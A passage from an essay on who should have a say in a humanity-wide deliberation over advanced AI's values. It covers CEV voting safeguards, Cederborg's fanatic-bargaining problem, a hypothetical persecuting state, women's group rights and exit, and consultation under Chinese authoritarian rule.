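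The Arbital version has a more elaborate safeguard. The AI works out what everyone would want, then uses the predicted values of the project's contributors to hold a single vote for or against the result. If the vote fails, the AI tries again, leaving out any parts of people's values that would mean disregarding everyone else if acted on with unchecked power. If a second vote on the new result also fails, the AI shuts down.

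The filter is easier to justify than a list of approved beliefs because someone who would exclude others can hardly complain when they exclude him. It resembles Forst's criterion of reciprocity. But the safeguard gives contributors a power that nobody else has, which weakens Yudkowsky's claim that the builders would have no special influence.

### Rewarding threats

The Arbital page suggested settling disagreements through an imaginary parliament in which each person has a delegate who bargains for them. The delegates negotiate as if a randomly chosen vote might decide everything. Cederborg (2023) showed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that this would give a few fanatics enormous power.

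Suppose that 1% of people want everyone else to suffer in hell, and that a good future is worth 1 to an ordinary person, an empty one 0, and hell −100. Under a random vote, she faces a 99% chance of 1 and a 1% chance of −100. The average is −0.01, slightly worse than an empty future. Her delegate would therefore accept a future worth nothing to her to avoid the risk, and the fanatics could demand everything. They need not be bluffing, because they would prefer hell for the others. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the random vote as a starting point.

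Cederborg proposed that the AI should count a preference about a person only if it shows concern for her well-being or she approves of counting it. This would stop fanatics from bargaining with other people's suffering. The rule would be harder to apply to an official who sincerely believes a prison camp is good for its inmates, because the AI would have to decide what well-being is. It might also ignore a survivor's wish to see her jailers punished, unless the jailers agreed to have it counted.

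### Four ways to treat a persecuting state with advanced AI

Orlenia is a hypothetical country of 60 million people. Its government holds half a million members of a religious minority in camps and controls one of the world's most capable AI systems. Other countries want to start a long reflection, which includes a worldwide ban on irreversible choices. Rawls and Yudkowsky never discussed such a case, so the links to their views are inferences.

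| Treatment | Who speaks for Orlenia | Who shares in the decision | Risk that the government acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | Nobody | Nobody | Very high |
| A hearing without a say | The government | Nobody | High |
| A say, with some outcomes vetoed | The government | The government | Lowest |
| Representation of the people only | Citizens and exiles | Citizens and exiles | Very high |

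*Full exclusion* is closest to Rawls's refusal to admit outlaw states. It denies the rulers prestige and any influence over the result. But it also silences the people in the camps, and it gives the government no reason to respect the ban. Orlenia might hurry to settle space or fix its AI's values before the other societies finished deliberating. The others could then respond only with sanctions, which might fail, or with a war against a very dangerous opponent.

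*A hearing without a say* would let other participants question Orlenia's envoys about the camps and learn what the government wants from the future, without treating that government as an equal. But the envoys could use the hearing for propaganda, and with no influence over the outcome, the government would have little more reason to wait for the outcome than if it had been left out.

*A say with vetoed outcomes* would let Orlenia share in the decision, but nobody could choose certain results, such as slavery or one group's permanent rule. Arbital's up-or-down vote is the nearest model. This option gives the government the strongest reason to keep to the ban, but it also makes advanced AI a way to gain acceptance, and other persecuting governments would notice. Cederborg's problem also returns in a form that no voting rule can remove, because the more harm Orlenia could do by leaving, the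 more the others would concede to keep it involved. Somebody must also hold the veto, and countries that distrusted the holder would have a reason to leave. The camps could stay open unless the organisers made closing them a condition.

*Representing the people without their government* fits Pogge's view and Yudkowsky's, since both count individuals. Only this arrangement gives the minority a voice of its own. But participants inside Orlenia would be in danger, and exiles might not think like those who stayed. A fair sample would also include Orlenians who support the camps. Above all, the government would keep control of the AI and might regard the arrangement as an attempt to overthrow it.

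The least bad choice is probably the two-body arrangement from the cosmopolitan view. Orlenia's people would join the discussion of values, while its government would negotiate only the ban. Other countries could assure the rulers that nobody would invade Orlenia or use the ban to get ahead of it, without giving them a vote on what humanity should value. This would still reward the rulers for having AI, but with security rather than a share in the decision. If they refused, the other countries would be left with Rawls's remedies of public criticism, sanctions and, if Orlenia seriously threatened their safety, self-defence.

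## Women, dissenters and the right to leave

A seat in a global deliberation can give its holder more power at home. If organisers ask a council of male clerics to speak for a religion, the clerics can tell a woman who questions their marriage rules that the whole world accepts them as her representatives. Sellers (2000) made a similar complaint about Rawls in a review also called *The Law of Peoples*. He argued that calling governments "peoples" makes it look as though their subjects have consented to them, and that treating authoritarian rulers as equals disheartens reformers living under them. He thought liberal governments may have to put up with such rulers but should not praise them.

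### Why group rights weigh most on women

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin studied this danger within liberal states. Some liberals want to give cultural minorities special rights, such as guaranteed seats in a legislature or exemptions from general laws, arguing that people need a secure culture to develop self-respect and choose how to live. In *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998), Okin replied that a person's place within her culture matters at least as much as whether the culture survives. A girl who learns from birth that she is inferior to her brothers gains little self-respect when the state protects the culture that taught her this.

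Okin argued that group rights affect women more than men. Minorities often most want control over marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance, and women spend more of their time and energy on family life. She also thought that one of the main aims of most cultures is men's control of women. Much of this control happens at home, where courts rarely see it. In 1996 an immigrant from rural Iraq asked the police in a midwestern American town to find his missing daughter. He explained that a cleric had married her and her sister, aged thirteen and fourteen, to two of his friends in their late twenties. The police arrested him and both husbands. Outsiders would probably never have heard about the marriages if he had not gone to the police.

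Okin concluded that women, especially young women, should take full part in any negotiation over group rights. Older women often help enforce the group's rules, partly because their standing depends on having raised obedient children.

The literary theorist Homi Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, objected that Okin made minority cultures look monolithic by describing them through crimes such as kidnap and murder. Okin's point about family law does not depend on those crimes. Bhabha also compared her preference for younger women to a policy of divide and rule. Organisers would deserve that comparison if they invited only the young women most likely to agree with liberals.

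### Nussbaum on decent peoples

In *Women and the law of peoples*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2002) raises the same concern about whole countries. She argues that Rawls would treat the same practice differently depending on whether a place is independent. If a Canadian province reserved its high offices for men, Canada's courts would stop it. If the province became a separate country and met Rawls's criteria for decency, other peoples would have to accept it as an equal, although nothing had changed for the women. A defender of Rawls could answer that Canadians share responsibility for one another's laws only while they share a country, which might explain why Canada should stop interfering but not why it should stop objecting.

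Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, also attacks Rawls's comparison between tolerating religious citizens and tolerating decent peoples. A liberal state respects persons. A woman may belong to a church that only men can lead, but the state still protects her equal rights, and she can leave the church. When Rawls extends toleration to other peoples, he respects groups instead, and lets the dominant group decide what the others are entitled to. Few people can easily leave the country whose laws shape their lives from birth, which was one of Rawls's own reasons for insisting that a society's basic institutions be just.

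Nussbaum argues that the same long list of entitlements is justified for everybody, including education, bodily safety, freedom of conscience and a share in political choices. Like Tan, she would rarely use force to impose it. Her moral reason is that people who make laws together are exercising their autonomy, which others should respect if the state meets minimal conditions of legitimacy. This reason is weakest in the cases that worry her most, because laws that women had no part in making hardly express women's autonomy.

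### The safeguards Rawls offers

In §9, Rawls considers decent societies where a group such as women has long suffered abuse that violates its human rights. He suggests that people whose rights were violated should form a majority of the body that represents the group in the consultation hierarchy. He says only that this "may be" one useful step, but he is firm that consultation must end the violations. Even a well-chosen body could only advise, but the majority requirement could keep a ruler from filling it with his friends' wives, unless he also got to decide whose rights had been violated.

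His second safeguard is the government's duty to answer dissent. He credits this duty with reforms for women in Kazanistan, his imaginary country, where judges agreed that existing norms did not fit the society's own idea of the common good. Because the example is fictional, it is not evidence that such reforms are likely.

The third safeguard is emigration. Rawls holds that because a decent society may give its religions unequal freedom, it must let people leave and help them to do so. One objection is that a right to leave is pointless if no country has to let the emigrant in. Rawls replies that many rights depend on somebody else's cooperation. The right to marry, for example, does not guarantee anyone a spouse. But being refused by every country is worse than staying single, because it leaves a woman under the government she is trying to escape. Rawls makes her position harder by holding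 that people may not migrate into another people's territory without its consent.

Rawls expected the main causes of migration to disappear in a world of liberal and decent peoples. One of them is population pressure, which he thought would ease once women were guaranteed an education and had "equal political participation with men". But nothing in his criteria for decency clearly requires a society to give women either.

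### Kukathas's case for relying on exit

Rawls treats emigration as one safeguard among several. For the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, the freedom to leave is nearly the only protection that members of a group are entitled to. Phillips (2007), in *Multiculturalism without Culture*, sets out the argument of his book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003):

1. Everyone has a right to live according to their conscience.
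2. People form groups in order to do so, and their ideas of morality and justice differ widely.
3. If members are free to leave and have somewhere to go, we should assume that those who stay accept the group's rules.

Kukathas concludes that nobody may impose one group's principles on people who have chosen to live in another. He admits that this would mean tolerating groups that leave children illiterate, force young people into marriage or inflict cruel punishments.

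The argument appeals partly because it takes seriously people who do not want to question their way of life. Kukathas suggests that a fisherman may have more interest in shielding his view of the world from challenges than in examining it. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that freedom of association is useful even to people who care little about freedom, because it lets them live by their beliefs together. A deliberation run this way would require only that a tradition's members be free to leave, which might attract groups that would reject any other condition.

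Kukathas denies that people are unfree to leave just because they would lose a great deal by leaving. He imagines being offered a billion dollars to remain a chief executive instead of becoming a professor. Leaving would be extremely expensive, but he would still be free to do it. Phillips replies that a person can do without a billion dollars she never had, but may not be able to give up her sense of who she is. The cases also differ because Kukathas would be no poorer after refusing the money, while a woman who leaves her community may lose her home, her income and her children.

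Kukathas points out that the people who leave a group are usually the poor and powerless, not the elites. About a fifth of the Amish, a Christian group in North America that lives apart from modern society, leave despite having little schooling. Phillips finds Kukathas's argument too complacent, but accepts it as a reminder that people can act for themselves even when their lives are very restricted.

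### What a real exit needs

In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), Okin argued that the women who most need to leave are often the least able to. They tend to have had less schooling than men, married young, and learned to put their families first. Her 1998 article cites Laurie Olsen's research on immigrant students at a Californian high school. The boys tended to feel that they could choose between two cultures, while the girls felt they had to find a way to live in both and knew that their families might disown them or send them abroad.

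Affection can keep people from leaving a community as effectively as fear does. *Exit, freedom, and gender* (Kukathas, 2012) quotes Raden Adjeng Kartini, a Javanese noblewoman who campaigned for girls' education and wrote in 1899 that she could break with the old traditions, but not with the love that bound her to her parents. Four years later she married the man her father had chosen, who already had other wives.

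Phillips asks what makes the option of leaving real. Her answers, together with the problem of apostasy, suggest five requirements:

- *Somewhere to go.* When Phillips wrote, a British government unit dealt with about 350 cases of forced marriage a year. Some young people it had moved to safe housing went back to their families out of loneliness, and then had to ask for help again.
- *Money.* The Hutterites, a Christian group in western Canada, own everything in common, so anyone who leaves takes nothing. In 1970 Canada's Supreme Court refused to give expelled members a share.
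- *Education.* In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school at fourteen, which leaves them poorly prepared for most jobs elsewhere.
- *No penalty for apostasy.* In 1995 an Egyptian court declared the Qur'anic scholar Nasr Abu Zayd an apostate and annulled his marriage, although he insisted that he was a Muslim and his wife wanted to stay married. The couple moved to the Netherlands.
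- *The ability to imagine leaving.* A person who has never known another way of life may not see departure as an option at all.

These requirements come in degrees, and English judges have gradually recognised this. In 1971 they upheld the marriage of a seventeen-year-old Sikh girl who had never met her husband before the ceremony, because nobody had threatened her life or liberty. In 1983 the Court of Appeal asked whether pressure of any kind had overcome the will of a nineteen-year-old Hindu woman who depended on her parents for money, and it annulled her marriage. By that standard, remaining in a group is weak evidence that someone accepts its rules.

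Leaving has drawbacks even when it is easy. Phillips draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who contrasted leaving an organisation (*exit*) with trying to change it (*voice*). If all the critics leave, the leaders have less reason to reform. Many women also want to keep their faith and their family while changing the rules on divorce.

Leaving also can't protect anyone from a worldwide decision about the values of AI systems, because it would apply wherever they went. Kukathas's argument assumes that people who leave can live under different rules somewhere else. If they can't, a woman's staying doesn't show whether she accepts the rules.

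### Dividing authority between group and state

Leaving is often unrealistic, but the state can step in instead. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, thinks scholars see only these two options because they overlook how the state itself helps make women vulnerable. Phillips describes a British rule that fits this account. A wife from abroad had to wait two years to qualify for permanent residence, usually without access to public funds, and relied on her husband to apply. The government could have helped her by changing its own rule, without interfering with anyone's culture.

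The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar proposes a more general solution in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001). She thinks states too often make women choose between their culture and their rights. She would divide each area of law so that neither the group nor the state controlled all of it. Marriage law, for example, determines both who counts as married and who gets the property and children when a marriage ends. Under Orthodox Jewish law, a wife cannot remarry in the faith until her husband grants a religious divorce, and some husbands demand money for it. Shachar's scheme could leave the religious divorce to a rabbinical court and the property to a state court, so the husband would have less to bargain with. If the rabbinical court failed to help the wife, she could take her case to the state at points agreed in advance. This would give the rabbis a reason to reform, since they would want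 to keep her as a member.

This gives women a way to put pressure on their leaders without leaving. But relatives may punish a wife for going to the state court, much as they would for leaving. The scheme also requires a state more willing than the group to protect her, and under the Taliban there is no such state. No world court could fill that role in a global deliberation either.

### An-Na'im and reform from within

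Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese legal scholar, places more hope in changes that believers make for religious reasons. In *Toward an Islamic Reformation* (1990), he develops the ideas of his teacher, Mahmoud Mohamed Taha. Classical jurists generally held that where verses of the Qur'an conflict, the later verses from Medina override the earlier ones from Mecca. Taha argued that the Meccan verses carry Islam's lasting message of equality, while some of the Medinan ones suited the conditions of the seventh century. Giving priority to the Meccan verses instead would give equal rights for women and non-Muslims a basis in scripture. An-Na'im welcomes dialogue with outsiders but thinks a reform will fail if Muslims see it as imposed from outside.

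An-Na'im's approach could persuade believers who would never accept a secular argument. But most Muslim jurists reject Taha's reversal, and women would have to wait until enough jurists changed their minds. Reformers also need protection from their own governments. Sudan hanged Taha in 1985 after judges declared him an apostate.

### The reform of customary marriage in South Africa

Monique Deveaux, a Canadian political philosopher, argues that the people who live with a disputed practice should negotiate over it. In *Gender and Justice in Multicultural Liberal States* (2006), she treats such disputes as partly about power and money, so the parties may bargain as well as exchange moral arguments. She sets three conditions: nobody may dominate the others, everyone must have a real chance to influence the result, and the parties must be able to reopen it later.

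Deveaux's main example is South Africa. Colonial and apartheid governments had written African customary law into rigid codes, under which a wife was legally a minor in her husband's care. When politicians negotiated a new constitution in the early 1990s, traditional leaders asked them to exempt customary law from its guarantee of equality. Women's organisations, including the Rural Women's Movement, opposed the exemption, and the leaders lost. The country's law commission then consulted chiefs, women's groups and legal scholars about marriage, and Parliament passed the Recognition of Customary Marriages Act in 1998.

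| Subject | What the Act changed | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Status of wives | Wives can own property, make contracts and go to court as their husbands' equals | |
| Entry into marriage | Both spouses must consent and normally be at least 18 | The groom's family may still give wealth to the bride's (*lobolo*) |
| Polygyny | A husband who wants another wife needs a court to approve a property contract | Men may still have more than one wife |
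| Property | Spouses share it by default in new monogamous marriages | Older marriages kept the old rules |

Many reformers disliked polygyny but feared that a ban would be hard to enforce and would leave women in polygynous marriages without legal protection. The Act also left customary inheritance rules unchanged, so an eldest son could still inherit ahead of a widow or daughters. The Constitutional Court struck that rule down in 2004, and in 2008 it extended the sharing of property to older monogamous marriages.

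The reform is good evidence that women can change a tradition without leaving it, and that they may choose a compromise outsiders would not have proposed. It is weaker evidence that negotiation alone can achieve this, because the constitution had already ruled out treating women as legally inferior, and judges completed reforms that Parliament had left unfinished. Organised groups also found it easier to be heard than wives in remote villages, many of whom still have unregistered marriages and may not know their rights. A global deliberation would start without such a constitution or court, so its organisers would need to guarantee women an equal voice before any bargaining began.

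### Assuming what women want

Women who are given a voice may not ask for liberal reforms. In the 1990s the anthropologist Saba Mahmood studied groups of women who met in Cairo's mosques to teach one another scripture. They worked hard to become modest, patient and obedient to God, even when this meant accepting men's authority. In *Politics of Piety* (2005), she argued that scholars who see agency only in women's resistance to such norms will misunderstand women like these.

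Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, gives a similar example from Europe. Some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show boys at school how they wanted to be treated. French feminists who saw the headscarf only as a sign of subordination missed these reasons. Phillips likewise warns governments not to presume that women from some cultures are less capable of making up their own minds. She adds that outsiders often make the opposite mistake and find it hard to accept that a woman who breaks with convention is still an authentic Muslim or Sikh.

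None of this shows that women who submit always do so freely. Mahmood's subjects chose to attend their classes, but other women dress the same way as they do because someone would beat them otherwise. An observer can't tell the two groups apart by looking, and a woman may not be able to answer honestly if asked in front of her husband or a party official.

### Choosing who speaks for a group

These writers were mostly concerned with states and the groups within them, so rules for a humanity-wide deliberation have to be inferred from their arguments. Suppose the participants are discussing whether AI systems in the home should obey the head of the household, and a council of clerics wants to defend a father's authority. A system that obeyed him could monitor his daughter's messages and stop her from leaving, so the decision would affect her much more than it would affect the clerics.

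1. *Explaining a tradition is separate from representing its members.* Shachar's division of authority suggests letting the clerics explain what their religion teaches about fathers, while daughters speak for themselves about living under the system.
2. *Women hold at least half of a group's places.* On questions about people whom the group has mistreated, those people should hold a majority, as Rawls suggests. They should include the old and the young, the devout and the doubtful, and organisers should not select them for their opinions.
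3. *Members can contribute without their leaders' permission.* That includes confidential contributions and evidence from people who have left. Leaders may reply but may not block them.
4. *Participants have a safe place to go before they speak.* Some countries would have to promise residence and support to anyone whose testimony put her in danger. This would fill part of the gap in Rawls's right to emigrate.
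5. *Silence does not count as consent.* Deveaux would let the parties reopen an agreement, but nobody can reopen an irreversible choice. Organisers should therefore ask the people most affected, in private, before making one.

A tradition in which men speak for their households would object to these rules, and strict demands could backfire. Parekh thinks it would be "impractical, dangerous, and counterproductive" to make communities reform themselves before they receive any rights. Organisers could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to the deliberation and leaving each group to run its own affairs. A council that refused to sit with women could still send a statement of its teaching, but it could not claim to speak for the women in its community.

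## Consultation and deliberation under authoritarian rule

Rawls imagined rulers who consult their people without giving each of them a vote, but he never claimed that any existed. Several authoritarian governments now do something similar, China's on the largest scale. Chinese officials hold public hearings, post draft laws online for comment and occasionally let randomly chosen residents decide how to spend a town's money. Organisers of a humanity-wide deliberation could use these practices to learn people's views without waiting for governments to change, but only if participants say what they think rather than what officials want to hear.

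### How deliberation can exist without democracy

*Authoritarian Deliberation* (He and Warren 2011) distinguishes democracy, which gives people power over the decisions that affect them through votes and rights, from deliberation, which is communication that influences people by persuading them. The two usually go together, but deliberation can occur without democracy. For example, villagers might convince a mayor to move a planned road because it would flood their fields, even though they could neither block the road nor vote him out.

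Authoritarian rulers have practical reasons to allow deliberation. *Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren 2017) explains that the Communist Party can let a few dissidents emigrate and can buy the loyalty of its own members, but it can't do either for hundreds of millions of people. Letting them speak may keep them from protesting in the streets. Discussion also tells officials things that frightened subordinates would hide, gives taxpaying businesses a place to bargain, protects officials from suspicions of bribery and spreads the blame for painful decisions.

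Baogang He and Mark Warren foresaw two possible paths. Deliberation may strengthen authoritarian rule by making it more competent and more popular. Or it may lead gradually to democracy, because people who have been able to speak come to expect it, and because officials may have to hold a vote when discussion ends in disagreement. They thought the first path was more likely in the short term, and knew of no country that had become democratic by the second.

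Xi Jinping, who took power in 2012, has tightened control over dissidents, universities and the press, but consultation has continued. In the city of Haining, people with a grievance against the government can choose jurors to vote on whether the complaint is legitimate. They choose from a pool of a hundred, forty of whom are ordinary citizens. The researchers He and Warren also counted official documents on public hearings in a Chinese legal database and found 193 in 2001, 1,833 in 2010 and 1,476 in 2016. These counts show official interest in hearings, but not whether anyone listened to what was said at them.

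### The Zeguo polls

The best-documented case is Zeguo, a manufacturing township in eastern China with about 120,000 permanent residents and as many migrants. In 2005 its leaders were considering thirty building projects that would cost 137 million yuan in total, but they expected to raise only about 40 million. They agreed to fund whichever projects a random sample of residents rated highest after discussing them.

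Fishkin, He and colleagues (2010) report in *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* that the organisers drew 275 names from a household registration list and offered each person 50 yuan, about six dollars, to take part. Of these, 269 answered a first questionnaire, 257 came to a one-day meeting and 235 completed the final questionnaire. Local teachers, trained to keep their opinions to themselves, led sixteen small groups, which prepared questions for panels of experts. Participants rated each project from 0 to 10 before and after the discussion, the second time confidentially.

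| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sewage treatment (average of four projects) | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| A main road through several villages | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Roads linking factories to main roads | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Second stage of a town square meant to improve the town's image | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Correct answers to four factual questions about the township | 31% | 42% |

Ratings tended to rise for projects that would benefit the whole township and fall for those that would benefit a few villages. Opinion did not generally move towards the views that men, business owners or better-educated participants had held at the start. The local people's congress then approved the list, and Stanford Magazine's *It's Their Call* reports that 84 of the 92 deputies voted for it. The township built all twelve top-ranked projects and none of the others.

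The township's party secretary, Jiang Zhaohua, had expected people to want roads and image projects more than sewers. His surprise at the result is good evidence that he had not arranged it. He also thought that giving up some power had increased his own, because people accepted the decision more readily. Zeguo held another poll in 2006. In 2008 it held one on the whole town budget, and deputies adjusted the budget after watching the discussion.

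The 2005 poll had several flaws. About 70% of respondents to the first questionnaire were men because households could choose who took part, which later polls corrected. The registration list probably left out most migrants, who usually stay registered in their home towns, so half the people living in Zeguo may have had no chance of selection. Many participants also skipped questions, and at most 167 of the 235 rated any given project both before and after deliberating. Fishkin and He had also helped design the process they evaluated.

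The most serious limit is that officials had drawn up all thirty projects. Participants could rank sewers above roads, but they could not use the poll to ask why the town had so little money or who should govern it.

### What taking part does to people

*A large-scale field experiment on participatory decision-making in China* (Wu, Mai and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence on which of He and Warren's two paths China might follow. The city of Chengdu invited residents to propose, discuss and vote on local projects. The researchers randomly chose which of 349 communities would start about six months early, then surveyed 7,851 people in 39 of them.

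Residents of the early communities were 12 percentage points more likely to say they had volunteered and 5 points more likely to say they had attended a meeting about policy. They were no more likely to have petitioned the government, which a separate group of respondents considered the riskiest activity on the list. They saw more need for the central government to improve (1.80 against 1.61 on a four-point scale), but were slightly more satisfied with the country's policies (4.91 against 4.79 out of seven).

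So participation seems to have made people a little more demanding and content, which fits either path. The results also depend on in-person interviews, and someone who had just taken part in a government programme might have felt freer to criticise the government, or more obliged to sound like a good citizen.

### Comments on national laws

Consultation on national laws reaches far more people but gives each person less influence. In 2008 China's government invited comments on a website about its plan to reform health care. *Authoritarian responsiveness* (Kornreich 2019) compared a random sample of the 27,899 comments with the revised plan. The more comments called for a change, the more likely the government was to make it. This is better evidence of influence than a count of comments, but officials may already have favoured some of the popular changes. The people who used the website also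 came mainly from privileged groups.

A stronger case involves a law on minor public-order offences. A 2023 draft would have allowed people to be detained for up to two weeks without trial for "hurting the feelings of the Chinese nation", a phrase that critics quoted by the South China Morning Post found dangerously vague. More than 99,000 people sent in 126,000 suggestions within a month, according to Caixin Global's *The Practice of Open-Door Legislation Must Continue* (2023). The next draft dropped the phrase and kept a narrower ban on clothing and symbols that glorify wars of aggression. The law passed in June 2025, but NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature, records another public controversy that December over the law's provision to seal the records of drug users.

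Delegates to China's national legislature also have some influence within limits. The political scientist Rory Truex found that they take up local concerns such as health care and land, but avoid political reform.

### Whole-process people's democracy

Since 2019 Xi has called this system "whole-process people's democracy". The State Council Information Office's *China* (2021), a government white paper, describes democracy as "a common value of humanity" and presents China's version as a new model of it. On this account, democracy requires public participation at every stage of government and results that serve the people, but not competitive elections. Decoding China's *Democracy* adds that the Party remains the sole representative of the people, so no one else may offer to represent them.

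Paweł Wargan and Jason Hickel defend the model in Progressive International's *Building Whole-Process People's Democracy in China*. They describe a neighbourhood where residents explained their needs before, during and after its redevelopment, and got a cleaner stream, a modern market and a canteen. Hioe (2026) replies that almost every state, including many authoritarian ones, claims to embody the will of its people. That is a good reason to distrust the label, but it doesn't show that the residents had no influence over the redevelopment.

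China's official figures for public consultation are large. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU, 2023) reports that the country had nearly 6,000 local offices for collecting opinions on draft laws. By 2026 it had more than 7,800, according to BriefGlance's *China Expands 'Whole-Process Democracy' Model, Integrating Citizen Feedback into Five-Year Planning*. A Chinese release carried by the news agency AAP says that an online consultation on the latest five-year plan drew over 3.11 million submissions, from which officials took about 1,500 suggestions, or roughly one for every 2,000 submissions. The figure doesn't show whether any of the suggestions went against officials' plans.

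Independent research is less encouraging. CEIAS's *Responsive Authoritarianism in China* (2019), a review of earlier studies, suggests that the government became less responsive as Xi centralised power. Teets's *Listening and Learning* (2024) compares the drafting of China's Charity Law in 2015–16 with its revision in 2022–23, using successive drafts, reports from expert conferences and interviews at five organisations. Charities still influenced the law, but her interviewees thought private meetings with officials worked best, and officials invited mainly large or well-connected groups to those meetings. Teets regrets this because people at open conferences learn from one another and form views that none of them held before.

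### Consultative bodies elsewhere

Saudi Arabia's Consultative Assembly is more like Kazanistan's institutions than the Zeguo poll is, because it is a permanent national body that advises the ruler. But the king appoints all 150 of its members, so its membership can't show whom Saudis would have chosen to speak for them.

Vietnam provides better evidence. The Communist Party controls who may stand for the National Assembly, but delegates can question ministers on live television. Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran published an experiment on these sessions in 2012, in which an online newspaper publicised what 144 randomly chosen delegates had said. On average this made no difference, but in provinces where many people used the internet, the chosen delegates participated less in debates and were less likely to be re-elected. Publicity can help voters in a democracy hold a delegate to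 account, but in Vietnam it probably also helped party leaders notice who was causing trouble.

Deliberative polls can work in poorer autocracies too. *Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa* (Fishkin, Mayega and colleagues, 2017) reports on two in Uganda, which were the first in Sub-Saharan Africa.

### Hidden opinions

People who fear punishment may pretend to agree with their government, which the economist Timur Kuran calls *preference falsification*. Researchers try to detect it with a *list experiment*. They show one group three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second, similar group sees the same three statements plus "I support the government". If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 60% of the second group supports the government, and nobody has had to say whether they do. The researchers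 then compare this figure with the answers people give when asked directly.

In 2019 Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg reported that support for the regime in an online survey in China was about 25 percentage points higher in direct questions than in list experiments, on each of four questions. In a list experiment, respondents say how many items on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick later found that more than 90% of Chinese respondents backed the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50–70% did in list experiments. In Russia in 2015, however, Timothy Frye and colleagues found that support for Vladimir Putin was nearly as high in list experiments as in direct questions. They later warned that list experiments can understate support, because some people report too few items whatever the list contains.

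The Chinese results are compatible with majority support for the Party, but they show that an organiser can't work out how many people disagree from a survey reporting 90% approval. A list experiment can estimate that number, but it can't reveal people's reasons for disagreeing, which a deliberation needs.

Fear distorts answers less on subjects like sewage, which Zeguo's residents had little reason to lie about, particularly in confidential questionnaires. But officials choose the subjects. The Diplomat's *The Rise and Fall of Democracy With Chinese Characteristics* (2022) points out that they also control the forums, timing and agenda, and can obstruct a consultation that threatens their careers.

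People who organise on their own take much greater risks than people who answer an official invitation. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts tested Chinese censorship in 2014 by posting messages on many websites. Censors often let criticism of leaders and policies through, but tended to remove posts about protests and other collective action. Xu Zhiyong, a legal scholar who had once sat in a Beijing district congress, started a movement urging citizens to claim their constitutional rights. Courts sentenced him to four years in prison in 2014 and to fourteen years in 2023.

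### The Charity Law and Rawls's guidelines

The revision of the Charity Law is a fair test of Rawls's six guidelines for consultation because organised groups spoke to the rulers about a national law. The facts below come from Teets's study, but the judgements about whether the consultation met the guidelines are inferences.

| Guideline | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers consult all groups | Officials invited well-connected charities to private meetings, while small ones relied on conferences and online comments | No |
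| Everyone belongs to a group | Patients raising money online for medical bills could comment, but had no recognised body to speak for them | No |
| Each group's body includes members who share its interests | Charity staff spoke for charities, but officials gave most weight to academics | Partly |
| Rulers decide, but weigh what they hear and explain | Officials adopted two articles almost word for word from one organisation's report; groups without contacts had to compare drafts to see whether anyone had listened | Partly |
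| Decisions follow the country's special priorities | The law made fundraising easier and kept charities under state supervision | Yes |
| Those priorities fit a fair scheme of cooperation with explicit terms | One participant said that officials adopt only ideas within a frame they already accept, and nobody had stated its limits | No |

China has rules that would help with the fourth guideline. According to ChinaFile's *China's Experiment with Deliberative Democracy*, the State Council has told officials to list their reasons whenever they reject an opinion. But Rawls also requires officials to reply again if dissenters find the reasons inadequate, and small charities could not count on getting even a first reply. Even if China fully met the guidelines, the detentions in Xinjiang would keep it from being a decent people in Rawls's sense.

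### Herr's case for non-liberal democracy

Chinese consultation is deliberation without democracy. The philosopher Ranjoo Seodu Herr argues that there can also be democracy without liberalism. Herr (2009), in *Democracy in Decent Nonliberal Nations*, starts from the kind of society Cohen described, which lacks equal votes but represents its members, hears their appeals and explains its decisions. Herr thinks such a society is already a democracy:

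1. Democracy rests on the idea that people with an equal capacity for political judgment should share in deciding their society's future.
2. People can have this capacity while seeing themselves mainly as members of a community, and while taking their deepest values from its traditions.
3. Even people who share a culture disagree about what the common good requires.

Therefore, a society that gives all these views an equal hearing and settles disputes by appealing to the common good treats its members as equals without adopting liberal individualism.

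Herr's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that members of a traditional culture can't think for themselves. She points out that many women in such cultures want a say in how their traditions develop, not liberalisation. She also cites South Korea, where Confucian values remain widespread under modern institutions. But South Korea has competitive elections and equal basic liberties, so it shows that people with non-liberal traditions can run a liberal democracy, which is a different claim from Herr's.

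Her conditions are also more liberal than they first appear. She requires participation free from coercion and deception, which is hardly possible unless people may speak, publish and organise against the government. Everyone's views can be represented equally even when power is not shared equally. Kazanistan's Christians, for example, might argue on equal terms with Muslims about the common good and still be unable to hold the highest offices.

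Herr expects such a democracy to exclude mostly foreigners who feel no attachment to the nation. An atheist who cares about the nation's future would count as a full member. People like the Tibetans are harder cases, because many of them don't regard China as their nation. Herr would treat them as a separate nation, but the Chinese government does not. China falls short of democracy by both her standard and a liberal one, because Tibetans, Xu's followers and others can't freely organise around their own ideas of the common good.

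### When the results count as a people's voice

Answers gathered under authoritarian rule are most trustworthy when people could disagree safely, everyone affected had a chance of being selected, and officials committed to publishing the result before they knew what it would be. Participants also need to be able to add questions or reject every option. Zeguo did well on safety, less well on selection and badly on the agenda. Its poll is therefore good evidence of which of thirty projects its registered residents preferred, but weak evidence of how they wanted their town governed.

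A similar poll on AI could be worth holding. Chinese parents might speak quite openly about whether AI tutors should replace teachers, and their answers could surprise both their government and foreigners who think they know what Chinese people value. A poll on whether AI should help the police find dissidents would reveal much less, because the people with the most to say would be in the most danger if they answered honestly. The first kind of poll could give people a hearing they would not otherwise get. Neither kind would show that they had consented to an agreement their government later signed, since they had no way to refuse it.

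## Whether liberal public reason can bind those who reject it

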